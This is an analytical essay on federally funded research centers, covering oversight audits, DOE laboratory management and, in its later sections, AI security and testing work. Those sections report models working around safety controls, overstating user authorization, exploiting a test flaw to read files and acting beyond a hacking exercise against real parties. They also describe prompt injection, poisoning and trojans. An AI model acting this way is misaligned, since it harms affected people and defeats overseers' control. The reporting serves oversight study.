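GAO's *Federal Research* (2019) found that all five of the Defense Department's study and analysis centers had conflict-of-interest policies that followed the department's main requirements. RAND runs three of the centers under a single company policy, so the finding covers only three organizations.

The policies mostly concern employees' private interests. The Institute for Defense Analyses uses software to check whether people starting a project have ties to companies in the field, and it can grant a waiver if someone's stake in a single company is below $15,000. A RAND employee who inherited stock during a project sold the shares. The CNA Corporation, which runs the Navy's study center, moved an employee whose spouse worked for the Navy to a different project.

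GAO relied on documents and interviews and did not describe testing whether employees had disclosed everything. Its review is good evidence that the centers have sensible procedures, but weaker evidence that the procedures catch most conflicts. The procedures also do little about a center's dependence on its sponsor, which remains even if employees sell shares that pose a conflict. In 2008 GAO had found more to correct elsewhere, and recommended that the Departments of Homeland Security and Health and Human Services revise their personal conflict-of-interest policies for FFRDCs.

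These safeguards are meant to justify giving the centers special access to data, but a defense center that wanted to use companies' confidential data might have to ask hundreds of contractors for permission. The Defense Department started a pilot program to spare researchers this work. By September 2019, six centers had enrolled 33 projects, according to GAO. Eleven were complete, and researchers had withdrawn another eleven because they found they did not need the data.

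### RAND's study of cost overruns

In 2013 RAND's National Defense Research Institute, one of the five study centers, investigated why major weapons programs cost so much more than planned. It concluded that the Pentagon needed to re-examine the assumptions behind its estimates of cost, schedule and performance. Officials told GAO that the study contributed to changes in the Pentagon's policy, management practices and training.

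So a center criticized its sponsor's estimates, and the sponsor seems to have listened. But this was a fairly mild test of independence. The office that ordered the study was responsible for finding the causes of cost overruns, so it presumably expected criticism. The Air Force had much more to lose from Lincoln's Summer Study in 1952, which threatened its bomber budget. The evidence that practices changed also comes only from the officials themselves.

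Better evidence was hard to find because, in 2019, neither the department nor the sponsors tracked whether anyone carried out the centers' recommendations. RAND had begun tracking what happened to its own recommendations to the Air Force in 2015. That year, the Air Force's five-year review of Project Air Force highlighted 28 of 207 research projects as examples of useful work. An Air Force official told GAO that RAND, whose work was under review, had collected the examples itself.

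### What sponsors know about performance

Defense sponsors assess their centers every year, usually by surveying the offices that ordered the work. Sponsors of six of the ten centers told auditors that they struggled to measure effectiveness because research results may take years to appear or be hard to quantify. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) also found that the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which oversees all ten centers, had no guaranteed access to the yearly assessments. The office was guaranteed to see performance information only when it approved the reviews that sponsors conduct at least every five years.

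Some sponsors had resisted the office's requests for other information, such as spending on individual projects. The department agreed to require yearly reports on effectiveness, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in its latest update, in June 2025.

The Navy hired an outside firm to conduct the required search for alternatives to the Center for Naval Analyses. The firm began with 1,645 possible alternatives and cut them to 21, all of which could do good work in their own fields. The Navy kept its existing center because none of the 21 had every competency it was looking for. That test is hard for any newcomer to pass, since the center had spent decades building that combination of skills. The Navy could instead have asked whether several suppliers together would do the work equally well, although it would then have had to coordinate them.

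The Department of Homeland Security has committed over $3 billion to FFRDC contracts since 2004. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2024) covers the two centers that the department's science directorate oversees, one run by MITRE and one by RAND. GAO sampled 118 of 732 task orders from nine years and examined how the directorate checked the centers' performance.

The directorate's yearly assessments relied solely on a survey of the offices that ordered the work. In fiscal 2019 it got back all 32 surveys about RAND's center, but in fiscal 2023 it got back only 25 of 54 for RAND's center and 23 of 50 for MITRE's. Nobody had checked whether the officials who did not answer were much less satisfied than those who did.

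From fiscal 2022 the directorate also stopped analyzing the written comments in full, so the yearly assessments included low scores with no explanation. The leaders of both centers told GAO that they had not received the annual results for fiscal 2020 to 2022, though they had heard about problems in other ways.

Even a complete survey would have a weakness, because it asks the offices to rate the center's objectivity and independence, among other things. An office that has received an unwelcome answer is a poor judge of whether that answer was objective, and a center that wants high scores has a reason to avoid giving unwelcome answers.

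GAO also found a risk that projects would overlap. Five parts of the department have their own research budgets and do not have to tell the science directorate which projects they fund, so the directorate cannot rule out that a proposed FFRDC project repeats one of them. GAO did not show that any project duplicated another.

All eight of GAO's recommendations to the department are still open. The new contract that the directorate awarded for one of the centers in January 2026 requires the contractor to look for redundant projects. GAO judged this insufficient because the contractor may not see every project and the directorate still does not have to check. The Bell Report would have left the search for redundant projects to government officials.

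### The "what" and the "how"

In the Energy Department the main complaint was the opposite. *Turning the Page* (ITIF 2013) accused the department of micromanaging its laboratories. ITIF, a technology policy institute, wrote it with the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Gallo quotes their complaint that a growing chain of command "preapproved and double checked" decisions that belonged to research teams and managers. The groups pointed to the hundreds of federal employees in offices beside the laboratories. Their agreement despite such different politics suggests that the complaint was not partisan, but it does not show how much research the approvals delayed.

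A commission ordered by Congress (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015) visited all 17 of the department's laboratories and heard 85 witnesses. It described an ideal in which the government decides "what" research the country needs and the contractor decides "how" to do it. For example, the government might ask for a way to keep an aging warhead reliable without nuclear tests and let the laboratory choose the experiments and computer simulations.

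The commission found that this relationship had eroded and that both sides were at fault. Some laboratories told the department about problems late, concealed their contacts with Congress and quietly started programs in new fields. The department responded with too many milestones, spending restrictions and rules about how to do the work, and each side's behavior reinforced the other's.

The think tanks wanted the Energy Department to leave most decisions to laboratory managers and judge the contractors once a year. The commission proposed that each laboratory and the department agree on a yearly plan of under ten pages. The laboratory could then carry out the plan freely as long as it kept the department informed, and laboratories that had earned trust would get more freedom than others. *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs*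 (Ambrose, 2016) reports that the department and two of its advisory bodies largely agreed with the commission's findings.

Two of the commission's nine members, Wanda Austin of the Aerospace Corporation and Charles Elachi of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, ran FFRDCs at the time, and its research staff came from another FFRDC. These members and staff knew the system well, but they also had reason to prefer lighter supervision.

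Relations were better at some laboratories. The commission found that Pacific Northwest and Brookhaven got along much better with the department than they had ten years earlier. In February 2016, E&E News reported that the commission's co-chairs had told Congress that laboratories under the department's Office of Science tended to have a less "broken" relationship with it. These laboratories are also FFRDCs, so the legal form alone cannot explain the micromanagement. The people involved and the risks of the work probably matter more.

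The commission also compared these laboratories with the National Energy Technology Laboratory, the only one with government staff. It thought this laboratory's research had not consistently matched research at the best of the others, and suggested that the department consider turning it into an FFRDC. The comparison is imperfect because only about a tenth of the laboratory's money pays for its own research, and its director also has to oversee a large contracting operation for the department.

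### Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory gave officials good reasons to supervise more closely. In 2000 two of its hard drives went missing. In 2004 the laboratory closed for seven months after staff mishandled classified data and a laser accident partly blinded a student. Gallo puts the cost at $370 million, a figure from a 2007 article in the trade publication *Greenwire*. Investigators later concluded that the disks reported missing in 2004 had never existed, which suggested bad record-keeping rather than theft. By 2016 the laboratory had also mishandled hazardous waste, and an accident during routine maintenance of an electrical substation had injured nine workers.

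After an accident, it is hard for the government to decide only "what" a laboratory does and leave the "how" to the contractor, because safety and security depend mostly on how people work. Congress expects the energy secretary to explain what went wrong, even though the contractor chose the procedures. The department can protect itself by adding approvals and inspections, often at every laboratory. Glauthier and colleagues report that failures at some laboratories led Congress to tighten its budget controls and order more reviews. Outside groups had already studied the laboratories more than 50 times in four decades.

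The think tanks argued that one laboratory's mistakes should not lead to new rules for every laboratory. This is fair, but an official who learns of a weakness at one laboratory has to check the others to know whether they share it.

Since 2002 the department has tried to rely less on approving individual decisions. Under its newer approach, each laboratory runs a system for collecting data on its own performance, and the department checks whether that system works. According to Gallo, the National Academy of Public Administration warned in 2013 that some of these systems were more mature than others, and that the department needed to verify that they could find problems before an accident happened.

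The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, rejected the commission's call for more trust. Its *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight* points out that the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) had accounted for two thirds of the financial penalties across the system over twenty years. It also notes that Sandia had illegally spent public money on lobbying, and that outside auditors had repeatedly found waste the department's local offices missed.

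The penalty figure is less striking given that these three laboratories received about 45 percent of the system's money in fiscal 2014, by the commission's own figures, and handle some of its most dangerous materials. They still had more than their share of penalties. POGO is persuasive that the weapons laboratories need outside inspection, but its evidence has little bearing on a physics laboratory that does no secret work.

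A sponsor can also replace the contractor. From fiscal 1998 to 2009, Congress required the Energy Department to open its laboratory contracts to competition unless the secretary granted a waiver. Each competition took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. In 2009 the department concluded that most of the new contractors had not performed better overall than the old ones.

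The government changed contractors again at Los Alamos in 2018, bringing in Triad because the previous contractor had a poor safety record. The change was only partial, because the University of California was part of the previous management team and is also part of Triad.

### Competition with industry and widening missions

Companies object instead that the centers get work without competing for it. A Defense Science Board task force wrote in 1997 that the lack of competition for much of this work was "not justified" and would not serve the Defense Department in the long run. The Professional Services Council, the contractors' trade association, argued in 2012 that private firms were at least as good at systems engineering. It conceded that FFRDCs had laboratories and test facilities that neither the government nor the council's members could match.

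The industry's case is harder to make for work that requires confidential information. GAO describes an Army research project that required knowledge of the Pentagon's war-planning scenarios. A company that did the study would have learned what the Army was likely to need, giving it an advantage over its competitors. This is a good reason to keep companies out of some studies, but not out of routine engineering that requires no such knowledge.

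The industry's case is therefore strongest for general technical services and weakest for laboratories with rare equipment. The Defense Business Board broadly agreed in 2016, and also questioned whether the department divided its limited staff allowance carefully among the centers. It recommended that independent experts review each center every seven to ten years, which would reduce the sponsor's role in judging its own choice.

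Critics use the term "mission creep" when a center expands into new subjects or works for new customers. In 1995 an Energy Department task force warned that the laboratories should not use their skills to justify entering fields that others already covered well. According to the commission, Sandia and Pacific Northwest each got about 35 percent of their money from sources other than the Energy Department in fiscal 2014, while Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, got almost none.

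Outside work can make good use of expensive equipment and leave a center less dependent on one agency, but it weakens the case for exempting the center from competition.

David Berteau, the president of the Professional Services Council, told Federal News Network that the centers could supply the expertise the Pentagon needed if they gave up work outside their purpose. In the same article, John Weiler, who ran an advisory group on buying information technology, accused MITRE of advising agencies and then bidding for the work that followed. Such bidding would break the ban on competing with companies. The 2019 audit covered only study centers, so it provides no evidence for or against his accusation.

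### The falling share of basic research

According to Gallo, basic research fell from 38 percent of federally funded work at FFRDCs in fiscal 2007 to 21 percent in fiscal 2024, while applied research, which has a practical aim, rose from 25 to 40 percent. Development made up the rest and barely changed, going from 37 to 39 percent.

These shares do not show whether the centers did less basic research in absolute terms. The centers still spent about $6.5 billion on it in fiscal 2024, or 21 percent of $31 billion. The shares also do not show why they changed. Sponsors may have pushed scientists toward practical results, or the centers may have changed how they label their work, since the line between basic and applied research is often a matter of judgment.

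The distribution of spending among the laboratories has also changed. The three nuclear weapons laboratories had total budgets of $6.4 billion in fiscal 2014, according to Glauthier and colleagues, and spent $10.7 billion on federally funded research and development in fiscal 2024, an increase of 67 percent. By the same comparison, three laboratories built around particle accelerators (Fermilab, SLAC and the Jefferson facility) grew only 11 percent. The comparison is rough because the 2014 figures cover whole budgets, the 2024 figures cover only research and development, and neither set is adjusted for inflation. But it suggests that the share of basic research could have fallen because weapons work grew faster, without any individual laboratory changing direction.

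### Pressure since 2025

Total spending at FFRDCs rose slightly in fiscal 2025 before inflation, but cuts have hit some centers much harder than others. MITRE laid off staff in April 2025, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory cut about 550 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce, that October. The laboratory also has to maintain its facilities, 64 percent of which are at least 50 years old. The Energy Department's laboratories have a similar problem. A 2024 White House report that Gallo cites rated nearly 40 percent of the department's facilities substandard or inadequate.

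Political priorities have affected other centers. In December 2025 the Energy Department renamed the National Renewable Energy Laboratory the National Laboratory of the Rockies, removing the laboratory's original subject from its name. Its contractor, formerly the Alliance for Sustainable Energy, is now the Alliance for Energy Innovation. The laboratory is a large center that spent $848 million in federal research money in fiscal 2024.

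The same month, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced that the National Science Foundation would break up its National Center for Atmospheric Research, which he accused of "climate alarmism". The center was still on the government's list of FFRDCs in February 2026. Its scientists' technical independence lets them choose how to model the climate, but doesn't entitle them to keep studying it if their sponsor no longer wants to fund the work.

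## 2020–2026: AI safety and security work at existing centers

FFRDCs and UARCs already do a good deal of work on AI, mostly protecting AI systems from attackers or checking that military systems work. They have done some testing of whether models reveal dangerous knowledge, but very little research on whether models pursue goals their developers did not intend.

### Attacks on AI systems

AI systems have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. An attacker can plant false examples in the data a model learns from, or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read and follow. MITRE lists such attacks in a public catalogue called ATLAS, which it compares to ATT&CK, its catalogue of the methods hackers use against ordinary computer networks.

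ATLAS divides an attack into tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting into a system. A technique is a general way of achieving that goal, and a procedure is how a particular attacker did it. A bank that finds something odd in its AI system can compare it with known techniques and look up defenses.

The catalogue depends on victims' reports, which companies are often reluctant to provide. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) worked with 15 partners, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Verizon Business, on a better system for collecting AI incident reports, which companies can share anonymously. The project also added case studies, techniques and defenses to ATLAS. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the partners, but the project needed the experience of organizations under attack more than access to unreleased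 models. The center is not one of MITRE's six FFRDCs, so its work is better evidence of MITRE's expertise than of what federal sponsors have asked for.

In February 2026 the same center investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent (a program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on its own). The researchers matched attacks on OpenClaw to techniques in ATLAS and mapped the order of the steps. They then looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on, since blocking one can stop several attacks. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense published the results and called OpenClaw unique because it can act without continuous human oversight, though many other agents can too. MITRE didn't need the developer's permission to study OpenClaw because the code was public, but it would need a company's permission to study an unreleased model.

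Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a Defense Department FFRDC, set up the first computer emergency response team. In the summer of 2023 its researchers decided that AI needed something similar, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The idea seems to have come from the institute's staff rather than its sponsor. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* lists the new team's tasks, which include responding to threats and security incidents and leading research on how to fix vulnerabilities. Such a team is useful once somebody has noticed a problem, but it is less likely to find a model that misbehaves only when nobody is watching.

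In 2020 the Applied Physics Laboratory released free software for planting "trojans" in AI models, as part of a program for the US intelligence agencies' research office. A model with a trojan behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. For example, it might recognize stop signs correctly unless they have a yellow sticker. Researchers need models with known trojans to test whether their detection methods work, and the software let them make such models without access to a company's systems.

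### Testing models for nuclear secrets

AI developers have trouble testing whether their models could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has that knowledge and oversees Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. In 2024 the agency began testing models from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude.

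NNSA staff began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to make it fail, in April 2024 and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot program due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The tests took place in a top secret computing environment, where testers could discuss information that they could never type into a public chatbot. Anthropic believed this was a first for a frontier model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, dates the partnership to February 2024, perhaps because the two sides reached an agreement before testing began.

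After a year of red teaming, the partners began work on a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic describes how they built it:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish possible weapons work from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to give the list to Anthropic.
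2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that could label conversations as they happened.
3. Using examples from the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels. Anthropic made changes in response and repeated the test.

The artificial prompts let both sides avoid sharing confidential material. The NNSA could not give Anthropic classified information, and Anthropic did not want to give its users' conversations to the government.

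### How good the classifier was

In the test, the classifier labeled 96.2 percent of the prompts correctly. It did not flag any harmless prompts, and it caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that it passed the other 5.2 percent as harmless.

These figures also reveal the mix of prompts. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. If p is the share of harmful prompts in the test, then

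p × (1 − 0.948) = 1 − 0.962

which gives p ≈ 0.73. Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas in real use almost no conversations are.

False alarms matter much more when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful. A classifier with the same detection rate would catch about 95 of them, but if it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms. The test was probably too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Anthropic does not give the exact number of prompts, but if there were 300, only about 80 would have been harmless, and a classifier with a false-alarm rate of almost 4 percent could plausibly flag none of them.

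Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, where it raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. But those prompts were deliberately alarming, and someone trying to build a weapon would probably be more careful. Anthropic reports that the classifier performed well in real use but gives no error rates for that use.

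The partnership is a good example of government experts contributing something a company could not get elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence for the FFRDC model. Anthropic credits the Energy Department's laboratories as well as the NNSA, without naming the laboratories or explaining what they did. The decisive advantage was access to nuclear secrets, which the NNSA's own employees also had.

Outsiders also cannot check most of the results. Anthropic does not run its own nuclear-risk tests or publish the NNSA's findings. The NNSA gives Anthropic only general guidance and high-level metrics, so even the company does not know exactly what the NNSA found. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it means the public has to trust both Anthropic and the NNSA.

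RAND's best-known test of dangerous knowledge was much more open. In a study published in January 2024, teams role-played planning a biological attack, some with the help of a language model and some with only the internet. Experts rated how workable the plans were and found no significant difference between the two groups. RAND ran the study in a division separate from its federally funded centers. The result applies to the models of 2023, which were far weaker than today's.

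### The dispute between Anthropic and the government

The NNSA's access depended on Anthropic's relations with the government, which broke down in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors.

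The order gave agencies six months to phase out the technology. The Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's products (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude without endangering their government work, and Buntz (2026), in *Can your lab still use Claude?*, described a "compliance scramble". This uncertainty had practical consequences for Lawrence Livermore, where Anthropic had already been rolling out Claude.

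The dispute was still causing problems in June, when parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Claude Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It is unclear whether the nuclear testing continued. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models covers chemical and biological risks but does not mention nuclear ones. This omission is weak evidence that the testing stopped, because the company never published the nuclear results.

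An FFRDC would not have avoided this problem, because its agreement with its sponsor does not bind developers. The government itself ordered the break over a disagreement unrelated to nuclear testing, and the break affected the laboratories.

In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) launched a cloud computing system with Amazon Web Services for secret information, including Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. The system could make classified testing easier, but testers would still need a developer's model to run on it.

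### Checking military AI

Several centers study whether the AI systems the Defense Department buys are reliable. In 2023 the Software Engineering Institute and the Pentagon's research and engineering office set up a center to study whether people trust AI systems as much as the systems deserve. Operators will miss a target-recognition system's errors if they trust it too much and ignore it when it is right if they trust it too little. MITRE opened a laboratory in 2024 where agencies can test AI systems in simulations before using them. Lincoln Laboratory works with the Air Force and MIT's campus departments on an AI research program that began in 2019.

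In August 2020, APL helped run a contest for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency in which AI programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. The winner then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0, partly by using head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because the planes could collide. The program had learned to win in a simulator, where a crash had no real-world consequences. The contest was meant to test how well AI could fly, but it also provided a simple example of an AI system pursuing the goal its training rewarded in a way people would not want.

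### Models with goals their developers did not intend

Much more capable models now show related problems in ordinary use. Anthropic reports in its September system card that its internal monitoring caught Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Anthropic thinks the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach.

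Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The outside group it names in its summary is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and is not an FFRDC. METR tested how well the model could automate AI research.

The table sorts the centers' projects by subject and shows what access to models each one needed.

| Subject | Projects | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| Securing AI systems | MITRE's ATLAS and OpenClaw investigation; the Software Engineering Institute's response team; APL's trojan software | Mostly incident reports, public code and models the researchers made |
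| Dangerous knowledge | The NNSA's nuclear tests, with help from Energy Department laboratories; RAND's biological study, outside its FFRDCs | Frontier models, which Anthropic supplied for the nuclear tests |
| Reliability of military AI | The Software Engineering Institute's work on trust; MITRE's test laboratory; Lincoln's program with the Air Force; APL's air combat contest | Mainly systems built for the government or for the contest |
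| Unintended goals | None of these projects | Would need deep access to frontier models |

APL's trojan work comes closest to the missing subject, unwanted goals that models pick up in training, since both concern behavior that appears only under certain conditions. But an attacker plants a trojan on purpose, and the researchers testing a detector know its trigger. Nobody knows in advance whether a model has picked up an unwanted goal or what that goal is.

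The centers do so little of this work partly because of the access it requires. The NNSA could learn a lot by asking a model questions, because its staff knew which answers were dangerous. To look for unintended goals, Anthropic also examined the model's training data and internal workings, as well as records of how its own employees used the model. An FFRDC's privileged access to government information helps little here, because nearly all the evidence belongs to the companies.

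### Is there a gap?

The Federation of American Scientists has argued both that existing centers leave a gap and that they are ready to take on more work. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, its proposal for a new center under the Commerce Department, makes the case for a gap. The proposal acknowledges the Software Engineering Institute's deep expertise in AI but objects that the institute's work is for defense. MITRE's cybersecurity center, which Commerce already sponsors, concentrates on security rather than on general testing of models. Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mainly use AI to speed up scientific research.

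The proposal had to show such a gap because the rules for new FFRDCs require one, but its description of the centers is still broadly right. The projects in the table are mostly about security or defense, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing unit, is small for the range of work proposed.

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists was more optimistic about existing centers. It suggested that MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses could act as outside assessors for the government's classified tests of AI hacking ability. These centers already have defense contracts, secure buildings, technical staff, and experience with AI and cybersecurity. The Federation accepted that adding an assessor would take extra time and money, but considered both manageable.

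The two arguments are compatible because they concern different work. Testing how well a model can break into computers is close to what MITRE and the Software Engineering Institute already do, so a center could probably start soon after its sponsor approved the task. But the center would also need the models, and the staff would count toward the limit that Congress sets for all ten defense centers.

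Research on unintended goals would be much harder to assign to the centers at short notice. They have people who know how to test complicated systems, some of whom could learn the newer methods. But a sponsor that wanted to make this research a center's main purpose would have to go through the same steps as for a new FFRDC. It would also have to explain why METR, university researchers or the developers themselves could not meet the need equally well.

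## 2023–2026: government AI bodies without frontier models of their own

A public laboratory studying unintended goals in AI systems would start with much less access to the technology, and much less understanding of it, than the Radiation Laboratory had. In 1940 Britain gave the United States the cavity magnetron, the key component of microwave radar. Governments were the only customers for the radar sets that followed, so manufacturers had a strong reason to cooperate. The laboratory's staff also understood the equipment because they designed almost half of it.

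Private companies developed the frontier AI models, own them and decide who may use them. They sell mainly to businesses and the public, so the US government has little power over them as a customer. When it stopped buying from Anthropic in February 2026, it cut off its own agencies. The US and British public bodies that test frontier models have never built one.

The closest modern equivalent to the magnetron would be a copy of a frontier model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. A laboratory with the weights could run and alter the model. But it would learn little from them about how to train the next model, whereas engineers could take a magnetron apart and work out how to make a better one. To train one, the laboratory would need a huge amount of computing power, and the developer would also have to hand over its training methods and data.

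### Britain's institute and CAISI

Britain and the United States both announced public bodies to test AI in November 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute, known as the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is much larger. In 2025 it reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. The American body, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News.

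Both bodies depend on agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release.

By the end of 2025 the British institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although some newer models took its experts much longer. In August 2026 it published a more alarming result from a test that asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

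A public body with no frontier model of its own found a model acting in ways that neither its developer nor its testers wanted. The task was hacking and the safeguards were off, so the figure of 9 in 43 does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. The test also caused some of the harm that such testing is meant to prevent, and the institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

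CAISI's best-known public evaluation, from September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could run the models on its own servers without an agreement with the company. The result suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI. It may still be correct, but the administration's interest in it is a good reason to publish the methods along with the findings.

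In June 2026 the administration reportedly asked CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, calls this censorship of a civilian agency whose work is meant to be public. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. CAISI has also lost two directors since April. The first left within days of being hired, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now filling in.

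The center and its parent still publish material on how to test models. In July, NIST announced a program that grades models on data available nowhere else (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). In October, Scale AI released a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with the center (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The center also drafted a guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it until 22 February. Outsiders can therefore learn how the government thinks models should be tested, but not how a particular model performed.

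### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, shortly before the request to CAISI became known, Trump signed an order that gave the leading role in testing to security agencies. Rosen and O’Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, set out its provisions for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The testing process has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST.
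2. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The government helps the developer select those partners.

The order explicitly does not require licensing or approval of new models. The administration finished the details of the voluntary tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. A White House official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

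Hickok accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. She objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, Congress's auditor. She is right that secrecy and oversight are separate matters, because the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish which developers took part and whether their models crossed the threshold.

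The order also leaves gaps in what the government tests. It covers hacking but not biological weapons or AI that speeds up AI research. O'Brien wants the NSA to consider models that companies never intend to release, since developers use their strongest models internally first. His colleague Theo Bearman points out that the order appears to give outside evaluators no role. He also warns that some evaluators working with AI companies have already had too little time to reach firm conclusions. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer less.

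### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump met the leaders of the largest AI companies, and some of them signed an accord that he has called "morally binding". On 4 October he announced a task force to deal with AI, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

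The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and other problems. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

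The accord set no dates for its four commitments. In early December its six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to some deadlines. By 31 December each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

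A company can therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditor may see and publish. The company also picks the auditor, which the Federation of American Scientists had criticized in September. With an FFRDC, the sponsor would choose the auditor.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department is the agency best placed to build a large model of its own. Its Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is meant to use the national laboratories' supercomputers and federal scientific data to train AI models for research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that agreed to help.

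There is no public sign that the mission has trained a general model comparable to the companies' best. Limited computing power may be part of the reason. The department announced its largest AI machine, with 100,000 Nvidia chips for Argonne National Laboratory, only in October 2025. But the mission also has a different goal. A model that predicts how a new alloy will behave could be useful to scientists without helping safety researchers understand how a general-purpose agent comes to work around its instructions.

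### What each level of access reveals

A laboratory without its own frontier model can still learn a lot if it has the right kind of access to someone else's. The table lists four levels of access.

| Access | What a tester can learn | What remains hard to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What the released product does and whether users can get around its safeguards | Whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or the safeguards are hiding it |
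| Unreleased model, preferably without safeguards | What the model can do while its developer can still change or withhold it | Whether it behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test |
| Weights | What the model can do after further training, and what happens inside it as it answers | Which part of its original training produced a behavior |
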